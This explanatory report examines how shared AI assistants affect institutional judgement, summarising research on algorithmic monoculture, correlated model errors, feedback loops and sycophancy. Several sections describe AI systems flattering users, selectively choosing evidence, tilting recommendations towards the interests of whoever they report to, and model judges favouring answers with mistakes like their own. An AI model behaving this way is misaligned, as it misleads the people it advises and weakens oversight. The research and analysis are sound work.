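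The losses in their examples are small. In one case with three candidates, the firms together do about 4% worse than with their own rankings. In another with three firms, each firm's expected result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard ranking model, sharing makes no difference. In a case with 15 candidates, the firm hiring second could do better by using the same list as its rival. A tool much more accurate than the firms' own rankings would leave them better off.

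The competition between firms doesn't carry over to one institution. Members of the invented inspectorate's committee vote on a single plan, and one member's vote doesn't remove an option from anyone else's list. The result is more relevant when an institution makes several choices from one list, such as grants, investments or safety projects. Kleinberg and Raghavan consider a committee that hires two people. It can take the top two names on its list, or hire the first and meet the next day to rank the remaining candidates again. Under their first condition, meeting again is better. If its rankings are as good as the firms' own in the example above, the committee hires the outstanding candidate 86% of the time by taking its top two names and 88% of the time by ranking again. The second ranking has to be independent, though, so asking the same assistant again may not be enough.

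A similar incentive problem may carry over too. In the committee of nine, each member who copies the assistant becomes more accurate, so an institution that rewards individual accuracy encourages everyone to copy. This harms only the committee's joint decisions, and no individual's record would show the harm.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2025), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, showed that in the hiring problem, when every firm chooses its source of advice in its own interest, the people hired are together worth at least half as much as under the best possible arrangement, for any number of firms and sources. They constructed a case that comes arbitrarily close to this limit. Every firm picks the source that reliably finds the single best candidate, so one firm hires that person and the rest choose almost at random. A different source would have led them to two good candidates.

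The bound rules out catastrophic losses, but it still allows a loss of nearly half the value. It also relies on assumptions that may fail inside an institution. It assumes that no candidate has negative value, but a bad policy can be worse than no policy. It also assumes that the advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly, a condition that an assistant could easily break by leaning towards the director's favourite. The guarantee weakens if the advice is biased, and if the advice can be wrong in any way at all, the possible loss grows in proportion to the number of firms. Finally, the bound assumes that firms choose their advice freely, while staff may have to use the assistant their employer bought.

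### The case for one combined system

Hedden and Raghavan reject two of the three objections to monoculture that they consider. The first is that monoculture shuts people out. Their answer to it depends on hiring having a fixed number of jobs, and they acknowledge that other settings differ. For example, one actor can win every film award. Approving a policy is more like giving awards than hiring, since every member of a committee can back the same bad plan.

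The second objection concerns people's control over their own results, including their ability to game the system. A single algorithm gives applicants one target to game, but Hedden and Raghavan reply that with several algorithms, an applicant could pick one firm and game its algorithm. That reply holds for a job seeker, who needs only one offer, but someone promoting a weak proposal needs a majority of the committee. If nine members judge separately, the promoter has to mislead five of them, whereas if they all copy one assistant, misleading the assistant is enough.

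They partly accept the third objection, that monoculture wastes information, and used simulations to test their proposed remedy, a combined system. In the simulations, firms hired from 1,000 candidates using imperfect estimates of each candidate's value. Firms that shared a single estimate, no more accurate than any of the separate ones, did worst. Firms with separate estimates did better, and firms that shared an average of all the separate estimates did slightly better still, because each hire drew on all the firms' information.

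This is a good reply to the claim that one system must be worse than many. In the committee of nine, an assistant that collected each member's independent vote and reported the majority would be right 90% of the time. But an ordinary assistant answers from its own training and whatever documents it can read. An assistant that combined votes would also need the separate judgements that many institutions hope to do without by buying one. Hedden and Raghavan similarly point out that an employer would have to keep collecting hiring managers' opinions.

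Hedden and Raghavan find the informational objection most compelling when it concerns learning over time. Suppose an institution has two methods of inspection, one better than the other, and its staff always choose whichever has the better record so far. If the better method has an unlucky start, everyone who sees its record abandons it, and nobody collects the new evidence that could correct the record. If several groups keep separate records, at least one will probably keep using the better method. Hedden and Raghavan prove that over a long enough period, separate groups are more likely to identify the better option than one group with a shared record.

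The jury theorem takes the available evidence as given, so it doesn't capture the harm done when a shared adviser leads people to stop gathering evidence. An assistant that summarised early failures for the whole institution could cause all staff to drop a promising method at once. Even a small share of people who like taking risks, or who don't strictly follow recommendations, can prevent this by generating enough evidence for everyone else.

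### Assistants that learn from the people they advise

In the models so far, the adviser's accuracy does not depend on the people it advises. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI system that learns from people's beliefs and then influences those beliefs.

Everyone in their model is trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each person starts with one noisy clue and gets no further evidence. Without AI, people repeatedly replace their estimates with a weighted average of the estimates of those they listen to. With AI, two equations govern each step. The first describes person i:

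new belief of i = (1 − βᵢ) × (average belief of those i listens to) + βᵢ × (the AI's current output)

Here βᵢ is how much person i relies on the AI. If the people someone listens to average 60, the AI's output is 40 and βᵢ is 0.25, the new belief is 55. The second equation describes the AI:

new output = ρ × (old output) + (1 − ρ) × (weighted average of everyone's beliefs)

The training weights determine how much each person's beliefs count in that average. The number ρ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower ρ means faster updating. If the old output is 40 and the weighted average of beliefs is 60, the new output is 42 when ρ is 0.9 and 58 when ρ is 0.1.

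People in this model end up agreeing with or without the AI, but the AI changes the number they agree on. Acemoglu and colleagues measure how far the consensus is from the plain average of the original clues, which is the best estimate available.

Even without an AI, conversation can distort the consensus. Suppose a majority group is twice the size of a minority group, so its clues should carry 67% of the weight. If people are ten times as likely to be linked to someone in their own group as to someone in the other, the majority's clues carry 78%. An AI could correct this by giving more weight to the minority's clues, but the right correction depends on who talks to whom and who relies on the AI, which designers seldom know precisely.

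Acemoglu and colleagues therefore looked for training weights that would improve on conversation alone at every level of reliance on the AI and across a range of separation between the groups. They found that a range of weights works when ρ is above a threshold, meaning that the AI updates slowly, and that essentially none work when ρ is below it. A fast system learns from beliefs that the majority already dominates and that its own earlier output has shaped, then feeds them back. The result concerns weights that must work across all these conditions, so a fast system could still help in a particular network that its designers understood well.

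If the majority is twice the size of the minority and gets more than 80% of the training weight, the AI makes learning worse at any speed, and the damage grows as the groups become more separate. When people rely only lightly on the AI, favouring the minority improves learning at intermediate levels of separation but worsens it at low and high levels.

Another version of the model has two topics, and each group has first-hand knowledge of only one. A local system for each topic, trained on the group that knows about it, improves learning on both. Replacing the local systems with one global system, which uses the same training weights for both topics, makes learning worse on at least one of them, because weights that suit the first topic give too much influence to uninformed people on the second.

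The advantage of local systems depends on knowing in advance who is well informed. That may be easy when the topics are engineering and payroll. It would have been harder at the inspectorate, where one member knew the crucial fact about complaints from a previous job.

The paper is about learning across a whole society, but it can be extended to an assistant that reads an institution's own documents, where the loop is similar. Staff write memos with the assistant's help, the memos go into the document store, and the assistant draws on them to answer the next person. The training weights would correspond to which departments write the most, and ρ to how slowly new documents affect the answers. An assistant that searches the store for every question would be among the fastest to reflect new documents. A guess in one memo could reappear in a later answer and look like a separate source, as with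 the prewar assessments of Iraq.

If the extension holds, an institution could slow the loop by keeping AI-assisted drafts out of the store until someone had checked them against other evidence. It could also give specialist teams assistants that draw mainly on their own records. The biggest difference from the model is that institutions keep receiving new evidence, such as inspection reports and audited accounts, which can help correct a mistaken consensus. The model's result applies most to questions where such evidence arrives late or never.

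## Mathematical models of an adviser that agrees

In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, people with opposite leanings ended up closer together, even though an assistant that agrees with everyone should preserve their differences. Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen, and also that an assistant that agrees with the person asking has a very different effect from one that agrees with the boss.

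### Agreeing with the asker or with the leader

The following model is an illustration made for this text, not a published result. A person rates a plan at x out of 100 before consulting the assistant. The assistant has its own view, m, which is the same for everyone, but its answer mixes m with the person's view:

answer = (1 − s) × m + s × x

Here s is the degree of agreeableness. At 0 the answer ignores what the person thinks, and at 1 it is a pure echo. The person then gives the answer a weight of w:

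new view = (1 − w) × x + w × answer

The gap between any two people's new views equals the old gap times 1 − w(1 − s). If w is 0.5, that factor is 0.6 for a mildly agreeable assistant (s = 0.2) and 0.9 for a very agreeable one (s = 0.8). Agreeableness therefore weakens convergence but doesn't reverse it, because every answer contains some of the same m unless the assistant only repeats the asker's view. The assistant would drive people apart only if its answers were more extreme than the asker's own view.

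If people keep consulting the assistant, flattery may only delay convergence, not prevent it. Five consultations with the very agreeable assistant shrink the gap to 59% of its original size, about as much as one consultation with the mildly agreeable assistant.

If the shared context contains the director's view, and the assistant mixes m with that view instead of the asker's, everyone gets the same answer. The factor is then 1 − w, or 0.5, for any s, so agreeableness affects only where people end up. The table shows two members who start at 30 and 70, when the assistant's own view is 40 and the director's is 90.

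| The assistant leans towards | s | First member (from 30) | Second member (from 70) | Gap (from 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The asker | 0.2 | 34 | 58 | 24 |
| The asker | 0.8 | 31 | 67 | 36 |
| The director | 0.2 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| The director | 0.8 | 55 | 75 | 20 |

In the last row, the member who opposed the plan now supports it, although the assistant's own view was against the plan. Members keep their differences when the assistant flatters each of them, but not when it defers to the leader.

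Real assistants probably lean partly towards the user's position and partly towards their own. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports a test of six models on 220 contested questions, which measured how far each answer moved with the user's stated position and how far with the model's own. When users asked for advice, all six models shifted towards their own position, by very different amounts. On public policy, they ranged from almost always complying with the user to pressing their own view or abstaining.

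Deference to a leader is harder to measure, but two studies suggest that it is a separate tendency. In *Loyalty Capture* (2026), eight leading models received the same information about an investment, except for two sentences that said whether the AI reported to the chief executive, the board or an external auditor. The recommendations tilted towards the personal interests of whoever the AI reported to, though nobody had asked the models to favour them.

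Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, compared the effect of a wrong answer from a user claiming expertise with that of the same answer from a "verified source". In seven of eight models, the source's endorsement overturned 45% to 88% of initially correct answers, and in most models it had more effect than the user's. In three open models, suppressing the internal signal linked to the source cut agreement with the wrong source by 65 to 80 percentage points, while suppressing the one linked to the user had much less effect. The study used trivia questions, so its results may not apply to a director's preference, which is not a verified fact. Still, a developer could plausibly stop a model from flattering users but leave it deferring to the documents an institution supplies.

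The illustrative model is a simple relative of older models of opinion. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes two of them. In DeGroot's model, people repeatedly average their opinions with those of others, as Acemoglu and colleagues assume they do when there is no AI. In Friedkin and Johnsen's model, people also hold on to part of their first opinion, so disagreement persists.

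Tomašev and his co-authors modelled personal assistants that mirror each user's values with a delay. Such an assistant pulls people back towards what they used to think, which protects differences between them but can leave everyone stuck with outdated values when circumstances change. The model concerns values across a society, but an institution could face the same problem if its assistant remembered everyone's old positions.

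### How much confidence agreement should add

Suppose a member is 70% sure that the video plan is sound, and consults an adviser that is right 80% of the time whatever the member thinks. If the adviser agrees, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives:

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.90

Now suppose the adviser simply echoes the member half the time and otherwise gives its own judgement. It will agree 90% of the time when the member is right and 60% of the time when the member is wrong, so agreement means less:

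(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.78

When the second adviser agrees, a member who mistakes it for the first will be 90% sure, although the evidence justifies only 78%. An echo never disagrees, so any disagreement from the second adviser must be its own judgement. The member's confidence should therefore fall to 37% whichever adviser disagrees.

Comparing notes with colleagues can make the mistake much worse. Suppose five colleagues report that an adviser who is right 80% of the time favours the plan. If the member counts these as five independent opinions, the member's confidence rises from 70% to 99.96%. If all five are repeating one answer, it should rise only to 90%. If the assistant echoed each colleague, the member learns only what those five people already thought. This is the problem of correlated votes for one person, who can see the agreement but not its source.

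### When the assistant chooses the evidence

An assistant can also agree by supplying examples and facts that fit what the user already believes. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models a person who states a hypothesis and asks for more evidence. The sycophantic assistant draws examples from the world as it would be if the hypothesis were true, whereas an unbiased one would draw them from the world as it is. The person treats these examples as unbiased when updating their beliefs.

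The model assumes that people state each hypothesis in proportion to their confidence in it, so the sycophantic examples match what they already expected to see. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over many people, the probability assigned to each hypothesis doesn't change. Individuals still become steadily more certain. If 100 people start 70% sure that the plan is sound, about 70 will eventually be nearly certain that it is and about 30 nearly certain that it isn't, regardless of whether the plan is actually sound. With unbiased evidence, nearly all of them would approach the truth.

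This process can strengthen a first impression that people already share, though it does not create uniformity by itself. If everyone has read the same misleading briefing note, most of them will become certain of the conclusion it suggested.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three were even. Many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". Over three rounds, a chatbot supplied new sequences, and participants revised their guesses and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

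| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list that fitted the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction on choosing sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one told to confirm people's guesses. Another chatbot was told to praise participants but not how to choose sequences, and 11.8% of the people who used it found the rule. This suggests that the choice of sequences mattered more than the warm tone.

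The experiment had no group working without a chatbot, so it doesn't show that the ordinary chatbot was worse than none. The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting sequences could also be due to chance. And the puzzle suits the theory well, because examples that fit too narrow a guess can never show that the guess is wrong. An institution, though, may receive contrary evidence from elsewhere, such as an audit.

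### False certainty in careful reasoners

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a longer conversation. The user begins at 50% on a yes-or-no question, and each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing each side as often as their current confidence in it would suggest.
2. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
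3. With a fixed probability, the sycophancy rate, it gives whichever reply best supports the user's opinion, even if it has to invent the evidence. Otherwise it reports one of the two pieces at random.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each sycophancy rate and counted how often users became at least 99% sure of the false answer. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it was significantly more common even at a sycophancy rate of 10%. At 100%, it happened to half the users, because the replies contained no information and the first opinion decided the outcome.

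These users are ideal reasoners only in that they calculate perfectly; they wrongly assume that the chatbot is impartial. The researchers therefore tried two remedies, the first of which restricted the chatbot to true statements. False certainty became less common but still rose with the sycophancy rate, because the chatbot could choose which truths to mention. The fall in recorded complaints at the invented inspectorate was a truth selected in this way.

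The second remedy, which helped much more than the first, gave users full knowledge of how a sycophantic chatbot behaves and let them work out the sycophancy rate as they went. At rates from 10% to 50%, false certainty was still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot, but at higher rates the flattery became obvious and users stopped trusting it. Some risk remained even with both remedies, partly because selectively presented facts are harder to spot than invented ones.

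A general result about Bayesian updating limits that remaining risk. If users start out 50% sure of the false answer and have accurate expectations about how sycophantic chatbots tend to be, no more than about 1% of them can ever become 99% sure of it, averaged over the chatbots they might meet. So the high rates come from users who don't expect sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a tiny increase matters across a billion users. It matters much less to a committee of six, whose main danger is trusting the assistant too much.

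### Allowing for flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann give a simple model of users who expect flattery. The assistant shifts its evidence by some amount towards the user's leaning, and the user subtracts the shift they expect. If they expect the right amount, they recover the evidence and move towards it, so people with opposite leanings converge as if there had been no flattery. Only unexpected flattery distorts the result:

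change in the gap = weight on the advice × (2 × unexpected shift − starting gap)

Suppose two people start 40 points apart and give the advice a weight of one half. If they expect all the flattery, the gap falls to 20. If the advice shifts 10 points further toward each person's view than they expect, the gap falls only to 30, and if the unexpected shift is more than 20 points, the gap grows. This fits the finding that extra sycophancy weakened the convergence.

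The correction works only if users know which way the assistant leans. Suppose the evidence points to 40, but the assistant shifts every answer 10 points towards the director, so everyone sees 50. A member who starts at 30 assumes flattery lowered the answer by 10 and reads it as 60. A member who starts at 70 assumes flattery raised it by 10 and correctly reads it as 40. If each gives the corrected answer a weight of one half, they end up at 45 and 55. The member who started at 30, an opponent of the plan, has moved 15 points instead of the 5 that the evidence justified, because they corrected for flattery towards their own view when the answer was shifted towards the director's.

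This could explain why the member of the invented committee changed his mind. An assistant that usually agreed with him but this time favoured the plan would have seemed unusually frank. Staff who are told that assistants flatter them may therefore be more easily persuaded by one with a hidden bias towards the leader.

Users can also encourage flattery by checking surprising answers more often than expected ones. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that wants its assistant to look as reliable on every topic as it does on the ones it advertises, and that gets no direct reward for agreement. If users check all answers equally often, the company's best policy is to exaggerate, because a well-informed source tends to give bolder answers. If they check surprising answers sufficiently more often, the best policy becomes sycophantic for at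 least some answers, because answers close to what the user already thinks are checked less.

The model assumes that the company sets its policy in advance to protect its reputation, and real sycophancy also has simpler causes in training. But the habit of checking only unwelcome answers is easy to imagine in an institution. Cheng and Reshidi point out that it makes sense for someone who is blamed for an error only when it leads them to depart from the status quo. Checking a random sample of all answers would remove this incentive to flatter.

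### Denial that spreads without persuasion

In all these models, people would prefer to know the truth. *Groupthink* (2013), by the economist Roland Bénabou, drops that assumption. It models colleagues on a joint project who all receive the same news about its prospects. Nobody has private information or puts pressure on anyone else. But people enjoy looking forward to success and dread failure, so when the news is bad, each of them can either accept it or explain it away.

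Whether someone accepts bad news or denies it depends on what colleagues do. If pressing on with a failing project would do further damage, a realist has to accept both the bad news and the losses that deluded colleagues are about to cause. The more colleagues are in denial, the worse the truth becomes and the more tempting it is to avoid. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle. The effect reverses if colleagues' misplaced optimism is helpful, as when a team keeps working hard on a project that is merely disappointing. Their denial then makes the truth easier to bear, so others are less tempted to deny it.

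Suppose the value of pressing on is H after good news and L after bad news, where L is negative. Let q be the chance of good news and d the share of each person's payoff that depends on colleagues. Realism and denial can both sustain themselves in the same group if:

(1 − q) × (H − L) < d × (−L)

For example, if H is 10, L is −10 and good news has a 75% chance, the left side is 5 and the right side is 10d, so the condition holds when colleagues' actions determine more than half of each person's payoff. When it does, and people have a moderate taste for hope, whether the group faces the facts depends on what each member expects the others to do.

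Bénabou's model gives a more precise meaning to the cohesion that Janis emphasised, as the extent to which members share one another's losses. Strangers with their pensions in the same firm could therefore be more prone to denial than friends who could easily leave. Bénabou notes that Enron's employees held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock, and that most never sold, although they could have at almost any point.

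Denial can also spread from managers to workers. Workers can lose their jobs because of a manager's bad decisions, but their own misplaced effort does the manager little harm. Under some conditions, workers therefore adopt whichever attitude the manager takes, and sincerely believe it. In Canice Prendergast's older model of "yes men" (1993), subordinates instead slant their reports towards what the manager expects to hear, without believing them.

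Bénabou's result assumes that people can suppress or reinterpret unwelcome news, at some loss to themselves. He cites experiments in which people underreact to bad news about their own intelligence or looks, but in 2013 he knew of no formal study of such thinking across a whole firm. He also shows that a similar contagion can arise without forgetting or pleasure from anticipation, if people prefer to find out later and their ignorance exposes colleagues to more risk.

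The model does not include AI, but an assistant could affect its cost of denial, which includes the effort of finding and rehearsing reassuring evidence. An assistant that writes a plausible justification in seconds would reduce that effort, so a weaker taste for hope would be enough to sustain denial. This extension fits an investment firm whose staff have their savings in its fund better than it fits the inspectorate, whose committee has little to lose personally if the video plan fails.

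In Bénabou's model, harmful denial always leaves the group worse off on average, but once bad news has arrived, everyone may prefer not to hear it. Members would therefore agree to protect whistle-blowers or appoint a devil's advocate only if someone proposed it before the bad news came, so an institution should set up these protections in advance.

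## Measurements of how alike the answers and errors of AI models are

The mathematical models used an assumed value for the correlation between advisers' errors. Researchers have since measured that correlation for AI models, and have also measured how similar the models' answers are, which is a different quantity. An institution with a single assistant needs to know how much one model repeats itself and, if it is considering buying a second assistant, how much different models resemble each other. The most important measurement is how often models make the same mistake.

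### Answers to open questions

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests from real users, with each model answering each request 50 times. They measured the similarity between answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A score close to 1 means that two texts have similar meanings. In 79% of model-request combinations, the model's 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

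A similarity score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing how answers with different ideas score. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues gave only the score for answers to unrelated requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of answers that met the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request.

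The original study's best-known example was its metaphors for time, which it described as forming two groups, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues sorted answers from 43 of the original models, 90% used a river and only 3% used weaving. Apart from many rare alternatives, the answers were even more uniform than the study's description implied. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics the researchers tried, and people have compared it to a river since Heraclitus. Answers from a crowd of people might be no more varied. The researchers tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that AI had written most of them.

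When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid clichés or to write as a startling poet, the answers became a little more varied by their measures. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. These rewordings mostly asked for originality, so they are a poor guide to what happens when six colleagues put the same worry in their own words. Jiang and colleagues found identical phrases even in answers to paraphrased requests.

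In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, usually eight times each, instead of using similarity scores. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, and "serendipity" made up 46% of the replies to "Pick a word". For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models with American students surveyed around 2004. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers.

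The gap remained when Parikh gave each model a single vote in 14 of those categories, so repetition by individual models doesn't explain it. The models' answers were as varied as 2.2 equally common answers would be, compared with 8.9 for the students. Models that avoided the top answer mostly gave the same second choice. In an earlier round with 44 models, even when asked for an unusual fruit, the models answered "durian" 44% of the time.

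The census included models as recent as GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8, so the pattern isn't confined to old models. Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen releases became more conventional, while several recent Claude models became less so. Reasoning before answering made 22 of 25 models more conventional. However, the test involves tasks such as naming a tree, which is very different from judging a policy, so it measures a model's habits more than its judgement.

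### Fashionable strategy advice

Similar answers are more worrying when the questions differ. In 2026, researchers led from Esade Business School in Barcelona reported in Harvard Business Review that they had asked several models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, for business strategy advice tens of thousands of times. According to IBTimes UK's *CEOs Around the World Are Getting the Same Generic Advice From AI*, the recommendations were nearly identical regardless of the industry, the context or the amount of detail in the request. The researchers called this "trendslop". According to Fortune (2026), the models tended to give the advice that best matched current buzzwords instead of the advice that best suited the situation.

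This is stronger evidence of a problem than the metaphors. Two people can both describe time as a river without either being wrong. But a discount retailer and a maker of surgical implants presumably need different strategies, so a model that gives both the same advice is probably wrong about at least one. Human consultants may have the same weakness, and Fortune suggests that AI might only be repeating an old problem in a new medium. A fair comparison would give consultants the same cases as the models.

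Trendslop also suggests what m, the assistant's own view in the illustrative model of an agreeable adviser, might be. If m follows business fashion, the assistant would tend to support a director's fashionable plan both because it is agreeable and because it already leans that way, while only its agreeableness would lead it to support a colleague's unfashionable objection.

### The same wrong answers

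*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. It uses results from two public leaderboards, Helm with 71 models and Hugging Face with 349. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, pairs of models chose the same one 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

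In a third test, closer to office work, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated a sample of the pairs themselves. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, deviations from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. At that level, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 1.5 independent advisers. The true correlation may be lower, because a quirk in a human rating counts as an error by every model.

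Buying from a different company gives limited protection against shared errors. On Helm, pairs of models from the same company chose the same wrong answer only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for accuracy. On Hugging Face, a shared company added about 7 points and a shared underlying design about 8. In all three tests, more accurate models had more similar errors, even across companies. They also made fewer errors, so an institution that upgrades its models could have fewer shared mistakes in total while its models' remaining mistakes become more alike.

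Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms filling the same kind of job. Each firm picked a model at random and interviewed the applicants that model ranked in the top quarter. About a fifth of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people at random, fewer than 1% would have got no interview. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, but even with a variety of models, applicants had far fewer separate chances than the number of firms suggests.

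Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their measure starts from the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. If two models are each right 90% of the time and err independently, they will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. If they actually match on 91%, they are halfway between chance and perfect agreement:

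(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

Goel and colleagues refined this older formula so that it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and reflects each model's confidence.

The researchers then had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a Llama model correct 67% of the time. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. If an institution uses a second model to check its assistant's memos, that model could likewise tend to approve mistakes it would have made itself.

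### Nine models with about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured what shared mistakes do to a panel that votes. The panel contained nine models from seven companies:

- OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini
- Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5
- Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro
- Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout
- Alibaba's Qwen3-32B
- Mistral Large 3
- DeepSeek-V3

Newer models have come out since, including some of those in Parikh's census. The panel answered 1,000 questions from each of three collections. For MNLI and SNLI, each model had to label whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For AlphaNLI, it had to choose the more plausible of two hypotheses. A hundred people had answered each question, and their most common answer counted as correct.

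| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between two models' errors | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective number of votes from nine models | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Effective number of votes from ten people | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 |
| Accuracy of the panel's majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Accuracy predicted for independent votes | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

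The panel's accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points below what would be expected if the models had kept their individual error patterns but voted independently. The best single model matched the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other two datasets, although nobody could have identified that model without the correct answers.

Unanimous answers were much less reliable than they looked. On MNLI, all nine models gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 9% of those answers were wrong. If equally accurate models had made errors independently, about 0.02% of their unanimous answers would have been wrong.

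Most of the obvious remedies failed. Rewording the instructions or adding randomness to the answers made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Keeping only the best model from each company reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93. The most closely correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. Established ways of weighting the votes, apart from one that gave erratic results, recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

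People disagreed on many of the questions, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But ambiguity can't explain most of the result. On questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. It had 1.99 on a separate test with fixed answers, in which the models chose the better of two AI responses. The comparison with people is less reliable, because the majority's answer was treated as correct, so a mistake that most people made would have counted as right.

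### How much agreement to expect

Whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that this baseline is partly the analyst's choice.

One problem is that questions differ in difficulty. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and two models each get 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones right. Each is right 70% of the time overall. In a baseline based only on this overall figure, they would be both right or both wrong on 58% of questions. But if they answer independently within each half, the expected figure is 70.5%. The extra agreement would look like monoculture, even though the models share no particular flaw.

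Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards using a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, including how tempting each wrong option is. The excess agreement shrank substantially, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

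Jo and colleagues showed that their method can miss similarity between models. It works out which questions are hard from the models' answers, so when all the models make the same mistake, it attributes the mistake to the question's difficulty. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlations nearly vanished, then grew again as they added other companies' models. For Helm, they could not tell whether the models were independent or too similar for the method to detect their similarity. On Hugging Face, the models fell into groups that seemed to reflect who had made them, and they concluded that some monoculture was real.

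*Nine Judges* allowed for difficulty, but measured it by how much people disagreed about each question. Even in the finer version of that analysis, difficulty explained only 13% to 34% of the lost accuracy. This does not contradict Jo and colleagues, because a question can be easy for people and hard for models.

Nine models might all recommend the wrong option because the question is hard or because they share a flaw in training. The difference matters little to a committee that has to decide today, since the decision is equally bad and the models' agreement deserves equally little weight either way. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy. A person or a very different model could catch the mistake if the question is hard only for models trained in similar ways. If it is hard for everyone, human experts may fail too, and the institution needs better evidence.

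### Where the similarity comes from

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) examined when in training answers become alike. In two families of open models, the answers to Jiang's 100 requests were already very similar after instruction training, before any training on human preferences. Yang and colleagues had found much the same for sycophancy.

Fortier and colleagues tested whether instruction training creates the similarity or only exposes it. They trained a base model on about 1,000 examples, including one metaphor for each of five topics. Metaphors that the model already favoured then appeared in 48% to 92% of answers. The model did not pick up odd metaphors from a single example, and time as a sandwich needed five to seven repetitions. Instruction training therefore seems mainly to strengthen preferences that the model acquired earlier from general text.

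Parikh's results support the same conclusion. Before instruction training, open models already ranked the most popular answer first among the leading candidates in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. If companies train on largely the same text, their assistants will probably start with many of the same tendencies.

Later training can still change how unusual a model's answers are. DeepSeek built V3-0324 and V3.2 on the same base model, but in Parikh's census of 105 models, V3-0324 was fairly conventional and V3.2 was the third most unusual. Much of that difference came from V3.2 varying its answers more, and it narrowed when Parikh removed the randomness.

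### Where models differ

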